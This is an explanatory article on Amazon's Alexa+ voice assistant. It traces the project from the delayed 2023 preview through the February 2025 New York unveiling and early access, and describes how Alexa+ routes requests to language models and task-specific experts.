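# Alexa+ early access, from the February 2025 unveiling to general availability in the United States

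## The original Alexa and its delayed replacement, 2014 to early 2025

Alexa+ is a voice assistant from Amazon that runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It succeeds the original Alexa, which dates from November 2014. Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in New York on 26 February 2025, began admitting users in the United States on 31 March 2025, and opened it to everyone in the country on 4 February 2026. During early access, the period between those last two dates, customers joined a waitlist and Amazon invited them in batches, free of charge. Amazon first showed a successor to Alexa in September 2023 and promised a public preview by the end of that year, so the first invitations went out about fifteen months late.

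### How the original Alexa works

Alexa is a program that people operate by voice. It runs mostly on Amazon's servers, and people usually reach it through an Echo, Amazon's home speaker with built-in microphones. The Echo Show adds a screen. Some televisions, cars and phones also have Alexa. A person says a wake word, normally "Alexa", and then a request, such as "turn on the kitchen light".

When the Echo detects the wake word, it sends a recording of the words that follow to Amazon, where speech-recognition software converts them into text. Other software then matches the text to one of the request types that Amazon's engineers have defined and picks out the details. For example, it might identify a lighting command, the kitchen lamp and the state "on". Alexa then sends the command to the lamp and plays a stock confirmation. In a Fortune investigation, *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate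 AI*, Goldman (2024) describes the system as a collection of small machine learning models plus thousands of rules that engineers wrote by hand.

Alexa handles questions of fact in a similar way, looking up answers rather than composing them. In 2012 Amazon bought Evi, a British start-up whose software searched a fixed store of facts for the right response, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025), a report the newspaper took from the Financial Times.

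This makes the original Alexa predictable. A request for a ten-minute timer produces a ten-minute timer every time. But people have to phrase their requests in ways the engineers foresaw, and generally make them one at a time. Customers adapted, and a former Amazon scientist told Goldman that they had ended up talking "in Alexa language".

Outside companies, such as taxi firms and quiz publishers, can extend what the original Alexa does by writing apps called Skills. Alexa passes relevant requests on to the Skill.

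### Why a language model is hard to put in its place

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text and generates replies, a word or part of a word at a time, by estimating what should come next. Because it doesn't rely on prepared answers, it can hold a conversation over several turns and handle phrasing that nobody planned for. A researcher who had been an intern on the Alexa team gave Goldman the example of someone who says "I can't see, turn it all on" and expects the lights to come on. He said that in early 2023 nobody had yet proved that an LLM could do this.

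Amazon wanted the new assistant to do errands as well as talk. Andy Jassy, the company's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that the next generation of assistants would be better at taking actions. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s CEO dropped a big hint about how a new AI version*, took him to mean AI agents. The industry calls an assistant "agentic" if it can carry out a task of several steps, such as booking a restaurant table, without supervision at each step.

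The method an LLM uses to compose new answers can also produce false ones, which engineers call hallucinations. Rohit Prasad, the head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence team and formerly Alexa's chief architect, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that hallucinations had to be "close to zero" and that nobody in the industry had solved the problem. Alexa's scale explains this strict standard. Amazon's September 2023 announcement counted tens of millions of interactions every hour. At ten million an hour, one error in a thousand would mean 10,000 errors every hour.

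Another difficulty is latency, the time between the end of a request and the start of the reply or action. People used to an instant response from a speaker notice even short delays. Bensinger's August 2024 Reuters report, *Amazon turns to Anthropic’s Claude for Alexa AI revamp*, cites one person with knowledge of the project who said that early versions sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a request and reply.

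Acting on a request was also difficult, because an LLM produces text, while a lamp or a booking service needs a command in an exact format, sent through an API (an interface that lets one program call on another). The model has to choose the right API from a great many and fill in every field correctly. Amazon acknowledged in 2023 that doing this reliably was one of the unsolved challenges with LLMs. In an interview transcribed in Rev's *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript* (2023), Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business at the time, said people would soon stop using an assistant that turned on the garage light when a child asked for the living room light. A machine learning scientist who had left Amazon told Goldman in 2024 that LLMs were still too inconsistent for a product with so many connected devices.

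Customers already relied on Alexa's old functions, so Amazon had to connect the LLMs to the existing system rather than start again. The software that translates between the two became a big obstacle, The Irish Times reported. *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025) reports that the switch made Alexa devices stop working altogether in some internal tests.

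### Half a billion devices and little revenue

By late 2024 Amazon and its partners had sold about 500 million devices with Alexa, but fewer were in use. Jassy spoke of "a couple of hundred million active endpoints".

The Echo sold well, but Amazon priced it at or below what it cost to make and expected to earn the money back later, mainly from voice shopping. Customers mostly used it to set timers and check the weather. A former senior employee told the Wall Street Journal, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." The devices division, which also makes Kindles and Fire TV sticks, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents cited in the Journal's July 2024 investigation, *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, reprinted by Kanebridge News.

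The losses continued for so long partly because Amazon used an internal measure called downstream impact, which credited a device with part of whatever its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon. Former executives told the Journal that two teams could claim the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's paid membership, they said, both teams counted a share of the subscription.

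Amazon's spokeswoman told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but former members of the Alexa shopping team said voice shopping brought in no meaningful revenue. Both claims can be true, because an owner who shopped only once counts towards the half, and the spokeswoman would not say how much people bought or how often. One explanation for the low revenue, given by Bensinger (2024) in *Amazon mulls $5 to $10 monthly price tag for unprofitable Alexa service*, is that shoppers like to see and compare products before they buy.

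In November 2022 Amazon was preparing to cut roughly 10,000 corporate and technology jobs, the largest share of them in its devices division, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2022). About two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. A senior data scientist on Alexa told Goldman that he had tried to warn his managers about generative AI in mid-2022 but failed to persuade them. Executives then spent the Christmas period urging their staff to find generative AI products that Amazon could offer.

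During 2024 Amazon also considered charging $5 to $10 a month for the new LLM-based assistant while keeping the original free. An analyst at Bank of America guessed that a tenth of some 100 million active users might pay, which at $5 a month comes to $600 million a year. The devices division had lost more than $5 billion in 2018 alone. Several of the employees who spoke to Bensinger could not see why customers would pay for the new assistant.

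### The preview of September 2023

Amazon showed the new Alexa at its second headquarters, outside Washington, DC. Limp said "Alexa, let's chat" and asked how his favourite football team, Vanderbilt University's, was doing. Alexa replied in a joyful voice, far less robotic than its usual one, and wrote a message reminding his friends to watch the next game. Amazon's announcement described a single new LLM, custom-built for voice, that would connect to hundreds of thousands of devices and services. Users would be able to set up a bedtime routine of announcements, lights and fans with one sentence, or ask several questions about a museum without repeating its name.

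The company promised American customers a free preview "soon" and invited them to register their interest. Amazon (2023) added in its round-up of the event that they could start the preview on Echo devices they already owned by saying "Alexa, let's chat". In an interview that day, Limp said that anyone with an Echo would get the preview by the end of the year. Day and Gurman later reported that Amazon's internal target for a test version was early 2024, later than the date Limp had given publicly.

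In the summer of 2023, Jassy tested a version of Alexa with generative AI by asking it sports questions, and it made up the score of a recent game, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Engadget's *Amazon reportedly bumped back its AI-powered Alexa to next year*. Jassy and his colleagues still thought the software was good enough for engineers to turn into a beta, or test release, within months.

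The preview "ultimately didn't happen", according to Thurrott's *Alexa’s Chief Scientist Details Why the Assistant’s AI Overhaul is Taking Time*. Amazon ran closed tests instead. In January 2024 Business Insider reported that 15,000 customers were trying the technology, according to Quartz, and in June Amazon told Goldman that it was testing the chat feature on small groups "on an ongoing basis". Some customers outside the company therefore used the new Alexa in those months, but an ordinary Echo owner who had registered in September 2023 had no way to do so.

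### What former employees told Fortune in June 2024

Goldman interviewed more than a dozen former employees who had worked on AI for Alexa, and they told her that the September event had been only a demonstration. The software had failed Amazon's "go/no-go" criteria, the internal conditions a product must meet before release. One former manager said it was very hard to make such a system safe enough and to test all of it.

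A research scientist who had worked on the model gave the most specific account. The model had 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that Goldman used for comparison. But it was trained on only 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. For fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks, his team had about one million examples, half of them high-quality, while Meta had ten million. He blamed Amazon's insistence on using its own staff, who were slow, to label the data. He also said that most of the team's chips were Nvidia A100s, when the more powerful H100 was available.

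Part of the shortage of training data came from how customers had used the original Alexa. A decade of their recordings contained many short commands but hardly any conversation, so the team had to generate artificial dialogues to train on.

The division's structure made things worse. Alexa had at one point employed 10,000 people, in separate domains such as the home, music and shopping, and each domain wanted to fine-tune the same model for its own purposes. When the music team trained it on music requests, it could get worse at controlling the home. This known weakness of neural networks, in which later training degrades what they learned earlier, is called catastrophic forgetting. A scientist from the home team said that finding a balance across twelve domains was "almost a lottery". Researchers can adapt a model in other ways, such as by writing better instructions for it, but the teams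 had lost many months by the time that was clear.

One former manager had concluded that Amazon would need to run two complete systems side by side for a while, one for the old functions and one for conversation. His superiors were not receptive. He said that when Amazon laid him off in November 2023, it still planned to abandon the old system and move everything to the new one.

The former employees also said that Amazon had put generative AI for its cloud-computing customers ahead of Alexa, and that privacy concerns had kept the Alexa team from using Claude, the LLM made by Anthropic, a start-up in which Amazon had invested $4 billion. Amazon rejected both claims. Its spokeswoman called the research scientists' details "dated" and said that the company had access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips. She declined to show how the new Alexa used Claude.

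Amazon was partly right about the dates. Many of Goldman's sources had left within the previous six months, which is recent for a project of this length, but the situation with Claude did change quickly. In August 2024 five people told Bensinger that the new Alexa would run primarily on Claude because it performed better than Amazon's own models, so any ban on Claude, if there had been one, was over within weeks of the article. Fortune (2025) later noted that a mix of models appeared to have replaced the single custom-built LLM of 2023.

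The technical complaints are well supported. Even Prasad, who had every reason to be upbeat, still listed hallucinations, latency and reliability in his January 2025 interview as problems to solve before release. The complaints about management are harder to judge. Employees made similar ones to Bloomberg and the Financial Times, but nearly all spoke anonymously, and the best-known named critic, the scientist Mihail Eric, had left Amazon in July 2021, well before ChatGPT's release.

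### The missed dates of 2024 and the internal documents

Amazon missed one reported target date after another. Business Insider's January report had given a launch date of 30 June. In June Bensinger reported that Amazon was pushing its staff to meet an August deadline. The Wall Street Journal wrote in July that the paid service could start that month, and in August Reuters reported that it was expected in October. According to Engadget, Amazon had tentatively planned the unveiling for 17 October but showed new Kindles that day instead.

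Bloomberg then reported that the launch had moved to 2025 and that Amazon had cut off access to the beta. Testers found the answers slow and sometimes made up, according to heise online's *Amazon apparently postpones improved Alexa until 2025*, and the new version was more likely than the old one to fail at setting a timer or controlling the lights.

The most detailed evidence from this period is in Del Rey (2024), *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, which Fortune published on 18 November 2024. The article drew on more than a dozen pages of internal communications that employees wrote between August and early November. These contained at least three dates in 2024 for announcing the new Alexa, the last of them 14 November, and all had passed by the time the article appeared. In a November memo, employees called latency "a critical issue requiring significant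 improvements" before launch.

Testers had given the new version a satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, below Amazon's target of 5.5. Del Rey does not give the number of testers, so the score may be less precise than its two decimal places suggest, but a gap of almost a full point is hard to attribute to chance. Amazon measured the score and set the target itself, which makes this better evidence than any former employee's recollection.

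According to the documents, Amazon also expected to launch with just over 300 Skills, compared with some 100,000 on the original Alexa. In an August memo, employees warned of "a high risk" that customers would resent paying a subscription for an assistant that did less with outside services. The difference in numbers probably overstates the loss, because the count gives abandoned Skills the same weight as popular ones. Several big companies had already withdrawn theirs. Amazon was also planning a different kind of connection that would let customers order an Uber or book through OpenTable by asking in ordinary words. It estimated that it would add around 200 such partners within three years of launch.

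Some older Echo models could not run the new Alexa, so 3.8 million people, nearly 10% of active Echo users, would be unable to use it on the devices they had. Amazon's marketers planned "recycle and save" offers to persuade them to buy newer ones. In September 2023, the company had referred to Echo devices that customers already owned without mentioning their age. The two figures imply roughly 40 million active Echo users, far below the half-billion devices Amazon often cited, though the user count may cover only some countries and many households own several devices.

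Del Rey cautioned that the documents were a snapshot, that any complicated project has such struggles, and that Amazon might already have fixed some of the faults. Lauren Raemhild, an Amazon spokeswoman, said some of the plans did not match what the company would eventually release, but she would not name them. She conceded that while LLMs are very good at conversation, getting them to perform actions accurately and reliably is much harder.

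### The postponement of February 2025

Two months later, Amazon still had work to do on the connections to smart lights and Ring doorbells, and on filters to protect children, an employee told the Financial Times. One of Amazon's partners said the company had pressed outside developers to prepare for the next Alexa and then gone quiet.

On 5 February 2025 Amazon invited the press to an event in New York on the 26th. Bensinger (2025), in *Amazon set to release long-delayed Alexa generative AI revamp*, reported that executives would hold a "Go/No-go" meeting on 14 February to decide whether the software was ready for the public. If they approved it, a limited number of users would get it first, at no charge. Amazon would keep the original Alexa running under the name "Classic Alexa", although one of Bensinger's sources said the company had stopped adding to it.

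On the day set for that meeting, the Washington Post reported another delay. Amazon had planned to release the new Alexa at the end of February but had postponed it by about a month, according to internal messages the newspaper had seen. Tom's Guide's *Amazon’s AI-enhanced Alexa reportedly delayed again* recounts that an Amazon employee told the Post that customers would not get it until "March 31 or later" and that it could be delayed again. The delay was due "in part" to wrong answers the assistant had given to test questions.

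The new date is better supported than the explanation for the delay. The date appeared in Amazon's internal messages, while the explanation came from a single unnamed employee, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers*, and the phrase "in part" allows for other causes. The explanation is consistent with what Prasad had said publicly a month earlier. It also fits a worry that several reporters had heard inside the company, that Amazon would get only one chance to reintroduce a brand people had trusted for ten years. Amazon kept the 26 February event, so it would be showing the assistant to journalists at least a month before customers could try it.

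## The New York unveiling of 26 February 2025

Amazon unveiled Alexa+ at Spring Studios in New York and told 9to5Toys beforehand that there would be no livestream. People outside the room had to rely on technology sites' live blogs. Siegler noted in *Alexa+ Minus the Users?* that Amazon had still not released a video about five weeks later. Amazon (2025) published an announcement on its website on the day of the event, but it rewrote the page in July 2026 to cover newer features and more countries. Reporters' accounts from the time are therefore the best record of what the company promised.

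### The speakers and the stage

Andy Jassy spoke first and promised a 70-minute presentation, according to TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa event as it happened* (2025). Ten minutes in, he was still talking about Amazon's AI work in general, including its customer-service and review-summary tools. *Amazon's new AI-powered Alexa is finally here* (Goldman, 2025) reported that when he turned to Alexa, he said he had been using the new version for several weeks and called it "really remarkable".

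Panos Panay then introduced Alexa+ and gave the first demonstrations. He had joined Amazon in 2023 after 19 years at Microsoft, where he launched the Surface line of tablets and laptops and led the development of Windows 11. At Amazon he took over the Devices and Services division from Dave Limp, who had presented the 2023 preview. Panay said people had used Alexa 20% more in 2024 than in 2023, but he conceded that it was often frustrating. Day and Gurman reported that he blamed the technology available until then. He argued that a chatbot alone would not fix this because it could not order groceries.

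Mara Segal, a director of Alexa, presented the features for documents, calendars and children. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, then covered the partners and bookings. Panay returned at the end to announce the price and release plan.

Amazon announced no hardware, according to Engadget's *Everything announced at Amazon's Alexa+ AI event* (2025), although many of the journalists had expected a new Echo speaker. The Echo Shows on the stage were existing models with a redesigned screen layout. Amazon did announce a new phone app and a website, Alexa.com, that would let people use Alexa+ without an Echo.

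During the presentation, Amazon played a film of delighted customers, a reel in which Alexa+ booked concert tickets and a restaurant and texted a babysitter, and a clip of children making up stories with it. After the reel, Panay said the next part was "fully live" and admitted he was scared, according to Engadget's *Amazon Alexa+ event liveblog*.

There are good reasons to believe him. Several demonstrations went slightly wrong, which would not have happened with a recording. When Panay pointed an Echo Show's camera at the audience and the picture appeared on a huge screen, Cherlynn Low of Engadget tested the feed by raising her hands and moving about, and saw herself in the shot. She described this the next day on a podcast, Hardawar and Low's *iPhone 16e review and Amazon's AI-powered Alexa+*. Her test confirms that the camera feed was live, but Amazon could still have rehearsed the question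 and prepared the software for it.

### What Amazon promised and how it demonstrated it

The main promise was that customers could say "Alexa" once and then keep talking, without the fixed phrasing that Panay called "Alexa speak". Panay rambled for a while before asking about nearby pizza places, got some suggestions, and then mentioned that his son thought Joe's was the best. Alexa+ replied that Joe's was popular with celebrities (Prospero, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Plus event*). Panay also said that Alexa+ could detect a speaker's tone, and when he sounded nervous, it tried to calm him. Asked whether the crowd looked "pumped", it answered that they were excited and paying attention to him.

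Demonstrators sometimes said "Alexa" again when the assistant seemed to have missed something, according to AP's *Amazon's new AI-powered Alexa promises to be your 'best friend'* (2025). Reuters' *Amazon debuts new Alexa voice assistant with AI overhaul* (2025) reported that Panay and other executives had to ask more than once to get a response on a few occasions.

Alexa+ would also remember what a family likes. Panay showed how it could store that someone in the household was vegetarian, preferred Greek and Italian food and avoided peanut butter, and said that its recipe suggestions would take this into account. In a side room afterwards, a presenter described the tastes of some dinner guests and asked for recipes, then listed the ingredients already in the kitchen and asked again. The second set of suggestions still respected the guests' tastes, according to SlashGear's *I've Always Tried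 To Avoid Using AI*. Alexa+ missed the word "salmon" in the list of ingredients but recovered once the presenter pointed this out.

Segal showed how Alexa+ could read documents. She had given it her homeowners' association's rules and asked whether she could put up solar panels. Alexa+ started talking over her and gave the right answer only after a second request, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* (2025). The answer was that she could, as long as the panels weren't visible from the front. She also asked how much oil went into her grandmother's zucchini bread. Alexa+ then used her daughter's football schedule to add the practices to the calendar, tell her whether she had to bring snacks to the next one and set a reminder for the night before.

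Rausch then had Alexa+ find a restaurant table through OpenTable, which he confirmed by saying "book it". He had it text a friend about the plan and order an Uber to bring the friend from the airport, and it gave an estimated fare. Engadget pointed out that the pickup, at New York's JFK airport, was hypothetical. The demonstration stopped well before the friend would have had to find the car, which at JFK can involve complicated pickup zones and even a shuttle train.

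Rausch dictated a grocery order to Amazon Fresh, the company's delivery service. He asked for everything for banana bread except the spices, changed one gallon of milk to two, and requested ideas for a child who was coming to dinner. The basket on the screen changed as he spoke. Prospero wrote that the feature "just works", but he also quoted Amazon's live blog, which called it "a glimpse of a future capability". Executives also showed Alexa+ ordering a takeaway from Uber Eats, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts LLM-powered Alexa+ with expanded automation features* (2025).

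In the ticket demonstration, Rausch, a Boston Red Sox fan, asked Alexa+ about the team's new players and when the team would play the New York Yankees. On stage, he had it search for tickets to the first game and set an alert for a price below $200, whereas the reel played earlier had shown it booking tickets.

Rausch told Alexa+ that his Miele oven was broken and asked it to find someone to repair it. Alexa+ listed several repair services, and after he picked one, it contacted the business through the website of Thumbtack, a marketplace for tradespeople. "A true agent does not require babysitting," he said. This was Amazon's most ambitious promise, because it meant letting the software fill in another company's web page unsupervised. The audience saw the request go out but could not tell whether a repairer would have come.

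Panay also repeated the 2023 promise of smart-home routines built by voice, and an Alexa vice president demonstrated one in a side room. The vice president told Alexa+ that he would be away for a week and wanted the lights to make the house look occupied. Alexa+ created a routine called "Away Mode Lights 7PM-to-9PM" moments later, according to TechRadar's *Up close with Alexa Plus*. Lance Ulanoff, who wrote the article, had found this sort of routine very hard to set up in the existing app. Alexa+ also turned off a lamp named "Sofa Light" when the request mentioned only a light in the sitting room.

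Panay's most popular demonstration involved music. He asked for the duet that Bradley Cooper sings, and Alexa+ identified "Shallow" and played it. It moved the song to speakers on the other side of the room and then to the television. When he asked it to jump to that scene in the film, *A Star Is Born*, it succeeded on the second attempt. Panay also asked whether anyone had walked his dog, and Alexa+ found the clips from his Ring cameras. Ulanoff noted that such video searches require a paid Ring plan. Amazon also announced Stories with Alexa, which makes up stories with children, and Explore with Alexa, which answers their questions. Rausch had Suno, an AI music generator, write a reluctant country love song about a bodega cat.

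### The partners

Amazon said that Alexa+ would work with "tens of thousands" of services and devices. Lazzaro (2025), in *Amazon's new Alexa+ may be its last, best chance to catch up*, gives one of the fullest lists:

- for food and restaurants, Grubhub, OpenTable and Whole Foods, which Amazon owns
- for rides and travel, Uber, Tripadvisor and Fodor's
- for events, local businesses and appointments, Ticketmaster, Yelp, Thumbtack and Vagaro
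- for music and television, Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Netflix, Disney+, Hulu and Max

Rausch's slides also listed Sonos, Samsung, Xbox, Tidal, Dyson and NASA. The large total is hard to interpret because it combines companies that can take a booking with every compatible light bulb and speaker. Amazon's leaked forecast had been for only around 200 partners that could take bookings and orders.

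Amazon named the Associated Press, Reuters, the Washington Post, Politico, USA Today, Time, Forbes, Business Insider and PC Gamer as partners for news and other current information, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Unveils an Agentic, Smarter and More Capable Alexa+*. Rausch spoke of hundreds of such partners, and TechRadar said it was one of them. Some of the outlets covering the event therefore had a business connection with the product. This doesn't seem to have softened their coverage, since AP and Reuters both reported that presenters sometimes had to repeat themselves.

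### The release terms given that day

Panay said that Alexa+ would "start to roll out" in March "and in waves over the subsequent months". Amazon representatives told reporters that it would come to the United States first, within the next few weeks. It would work only in English. During early access, owners of an Echo Show 8, 10, 15 or 21 would have priority, and anyone else could buy one to be among the first admitted. Once admitted, customers could also use Alexa+ on other compatible devices, on the website and in the app. It would cost nothing extra with Prime and $19.99 a month without it.

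Amazon representatives told Prospero that the company gave priority to devices with screens because it had designed Alexa+ to use pictures as well as speech and still had to work out a voice-only version. The choice left out most Alexa device owners, since screenless speakers such as the Echo Dot far outnumbered Echo Shows.

Panay also said that Alexa+ would eventually run on "almost every" Alexa device Amazon had shipped. The exceptions were the first-generation Echo, Echo Dot, Echo Plus and Echo Spot; the Echo Tap; and the first two generations of the Echo Show. These would keep the original Alexa, and owners of newer devices could keep it too. Other manufacturers' products with Alexa built in, such as some Sonos speakers, would not get Alexa+ until later.

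Amazon gave a starting month but no date by which everyone would have access. Siegler observed that the company had not even committed to 2025.

### What the audience could check

After the presentation, Amazon led the journalists to about half a dozen side rooms, where they could watch and hear its staff talk to Alexa+ but not take part, wrote Patterson (2025) in *I saw Alexa+ in action. Here are my 8 biggest takeaways*. Amazon's staff kept assuring him that this was the live product. The exchanges sounded genuine to Patterson, who had spent a fair amount of time with ChatGPT's voice mode, but he thought the presenters were probably following a script and repeating the same commands.

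Reuters reported on the day of the unveiling that Amazon had not let the media test the service. In Reuters' May article *Alexa+, tell me where you are*, Avi Greengart, an analyst who had attended, said the restriction could be seen as an early warning sign. He said product managers performed well-rehearsed routines and answered only limited questions. Amazon had been more open at other launches, letting people handle its Fire Phone at the 2014 unveiling and letting reviewers try its new colour Kindle in October 2024.

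There was at least one exception. Ulanoff wrote that he asked Alexa+ himself for a dinner for vegetarians who like meat substitutes. It suggested dishes made with Beyond Meat, and vegetarian side dishes when he asked for sides. TechRadar's live blog reported that its team could not test-drive anything on site, so one presenter probably let him do this as a favour. The exchange is still useful evidence because he chose at least some of the words, although groceries were a subject Amazon had prepared.

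The audience could see that Alexa+ understood loosely worded requests and kept track of a conversation, at least on prepared subjects. They could not test it with an unexpected question, in an ordinary home full of mismatched devices, or on a booking that someone then had to rely on. Its speed is less certain, because Ulanoff found the responses quick but insiders had described delays before the event.

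### First reactions

Most of those who attended were impressed. Ulanoff called Alexa+ "the change Alexa desperately needed". Patterson was surprised by how smoothly the demonstrations went and thought Alexa+ got most vague requests right. SlashGear's writer, who had distrusted Alexa since its release, was surprised to find the kitchen features hard to resist, particularly because Prime members would pay nothing extra. Stuff liked the routines created by voice and the help with calendars.

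The same writers had reservations. Stuff complained of long-winded answers to simple questions, such as which song ends *The Breakfast Club*. SlashGear's writer worried about trusting a system prone to hallucinations with a household's food sensitivities. Ulanoff had questions about privacy, and Goldman noted that Amazon had not commented on data privacy or safety. A week later, in Tom's Guide's *Alexa+*, Prospero asked how people who had used Alexa for years as a kitchen timer would discover what the new version could do.

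Devindra Hardawar, Low's co-host on the Engadget podcast, doubted that he could rely on Alexa+. If it gave a parent the wrong date for bringing the team's snacks, he said, the parent would take the blame, so people would have to check its answers. He would rather spend five minutes booking a table on his phone, or have Alexa+ prepare an order for him to approve. Low was more hopeful and thought the links to outside companies were the most interesting part, because chatbots so far could write things for people but rarely carry out tasks for them.

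Most of the praise was for how well Alexa+ understood people, which the audience had seen for themselves. Doubters questioned whether its answers and bookings would be right when nobody was checking, and a demonstration of this kind could not settle that.

M.G. Siegler, a technology blogger who had not seen the demonstrations, was the most persistent sceptic. In *Alexa, I'm Skeptical* (2025), he asked whether the new assistant was actually better, but he softened his doubts at first because attendees seemed "at least mildly impressed". He wrote in *Is Amazon Writing Checks that Alexa+ Can't Cash?* that he became more doubtful than before after listening to a long podcast interview in which Panay praised his team and, in Siegler's view, avoided nearly every question. He gave Amazon credit for demonstrating Alexa+ live. Apple had presented its overhaul of Siri in pre-recorded videos in June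 2024 and had still not released the main features, and Siegler thought Alexa+ was probably closer to working than the new Siri.

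## How Alexa+ handles a request

In July 2025 Panay gave an example of a request Alexa+ could handle, in which a customer tells Alexa to start dimming the lights every night at 8:30 "and then lock the doors". He counted four commands in that sentence and said that setting them up in the Alexa app used to take at least a dozen and a half steps (Del Rey, 2025, *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*).

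Amazon has explained in general terms how Alexa+ handles such requests. It published a technical post on the day of the unveiling, and Patel questioned Panay about the design the next day in *Amazon's Panos Panay on the long road to Alexa's AI overhaul*. Luu Tran, an engineer on Alexa+, and Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the Alexa AI product team, gave the fullest account in December 2025 at the annual conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* gives a machine-made transcript of their talk. Their main example was Rupanagudi's request to be alerted on any day when nobody had fed his dog, Daisy, by noon.

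### From the spoken sentence to the locked door

Together, these accounts describe seven stages, though how Panay's sentence would pass through them is an inference. An "expert" is a group of systems and instructions that handles one type of task.

| Stage | What Amazon has described | Panay's sentence (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | The system looks up the device, its time zone and the customer's account | The time zone settles which 8:30 the customer means |
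| Speech | Software recognises the words and picks up cues from the tone of voice | The whole sentence matters, including "and then" |
| Choice of model | A routing model picks the model that suits the request | A schedule with several actions probably needs an LLM |
| Context | The system adds relevant facts, such as which devices are in the home | It adds the names of the lights and door locks |
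| Choice of expert | The LLM picks the expert that can do the job | It needs the expert for routines |
| API and values | The LLM picks an API and fills in details such as time and frequency | Every day, 8:30 pm, dim the lights, lock the doors |
| Reply | Alexa+ saves the routine and reports success or any errors | It tells the customer that the routine is ready |

The stages overlap. Tran said the system can start looking for an expert that handles reminders when it has heard only "let me know when". "Every night at" would be a similar early clue.

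He thought choosing the expert was probably the most difficult and important stage, because a mistake there is very hard to recover from. The request about Daisy could have gone to an expert for notifications, reminders or calendars. If Panay's sentence went to an expert that controls lights directly, the lights might dim as soon as he finished speaking.

The sentence also doesn't specify how dim the lights should get or how quickly, and "the lights in the house" probably excludes the porch light. The LLM has to fill these gaps with sensible assumptions or ask the user.

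When a customer asks for a routine by voice, Alexa saves it in the app, according to Amazon's help page *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*. The LLM therefore probably finishes its work within seconds, and ordinary software can run the saved list of actions at 8:30 each night. The customer can also check the list, which is worth doing because the spoken confirmation may be wrong. In a test described in matter-smarthome's *AI Trend*, Alexa+ confirmed that a morning routine would turn on the lights only if it was still dark. In the app, however, the condition applied to the whole routine, including the coffee maker and the heating.

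### The language models

Amazon runs the LLMs through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many companies and makes it easy to swap one for another. During early access, Alexa+ mainly used Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude models. Lazzaro noted that Amazon's investment in Anthropic had by then reached $8 billion.

Panay told Patel that roughly 70% of spoken requests went to Nova and 30% to Anthropic's models, though the split changed with use. Six months earlier, Bensinger's sources had expected the new Alexa to run primarily on Claude, so Amazon seems to have shifted towards its own models before the unveiling. The percentages count requests, so Claude's share of the work would have been more than 30% if it received the harder ones.

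A model also chooses which model answers. Panay said that it aims first for understanding, then for accuracy and then for speed, but he would not explain how. He told Ulanoff, in *'It's astonishing to watch the usage patterns' on Alexa+*, that customers have no say in the choice and probably can't tell which model is answering. Mike Krieger of Anthropic, who attended the unveiling, told Patel that he could sometimes tell because he knew his company's model so well.

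Rausch gave price, latency and accuracy as reasons for starting with Nova, according to TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*. He had an obvious interest in praising Amazon's models. He also called the system "model agnostic", and in VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa* he said Alexa would keep using the best models available on Bedrock.

By June 2026, after early access had ended, Rausch counted more than 70 models in Alexa+, with Amazon's own handling most of the traffic. He told Heater (2026), in *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era*, that Amazon trains and adjusts the models for different tasks. The models may not all be LLMs. Tran said that Alexa+ also uses many smaller machine learning models, each built for one job, and pointed out that "Alexa, stop" doesn't need an LLM. He also gave the example of a parent who emails a school schedule to Alexa+ and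 later asks when homework is due. An LLM could answer, but it would have to process the whole document. Panay told Patel that Alexa+ handles simple commands more simply, some of them on the device itself.

### The experts

Patel compared experts to apps on a phone. Panay's favourite example used two experts. As he was leaving the house, he asked Alexa+ to show photos of Mary, who lives with him, as a slideshow with music. The photo expert found the pictures and called the music expert to choose a playlist, and the slideshow started in under two seconds. He then asked for something Mary would like, without repeating "Alexa", and the music changed.

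Experts replace Skills in Alexa+, according to *With Alexa Plus, Amazon finally reinvents its best product* (Tuohy, 2025). Developers of early Skills had to list the exact phrases people might use, and customers had to remember to say "Alexa, ask" followed by the Skill's name. With Alexa+, a developer describes what a service can do, and the LLM determines when to use it. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (All Things Distributed, 2025), a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, gives the example of a customer who wants rustic white picture frames, "around 11 by 17". Alexa+ turns this into a structured product search and retains the details as the customer narrows the search.

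Amazon had already planned this for the 2023 version. *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (2023) asked developers for their API definitions, plain-language descriptions and examples of when to call each API. Alexa would then call the LLM repeatedly until it had completed the task.

Tran said that the examples helped at first, because the early models needed to see a spoken request beside the correct API call. Each time the team found a bug, it added another example, and eventually accuracy fell. The prompt, the text that the system gives the LLM, had become so long that the model overlooked parts of it or copied particular cases too closely. Some examples contradicted others. Even a redundant instruction, to use the "create reminder" API to create a reminder, did harm. The team removed many of the examples and redesigned the APIs so that the model could tell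 what they did without examples.

Panay told Patel that smart-home products already compatible with Alexa worked with Alexa+ without any new code from their makers, so Amazon must have kept at least part of the way they connect. His statement to Tuohy that Alexa+ contained nothing of the original Alexa can therefore only be true of the core.

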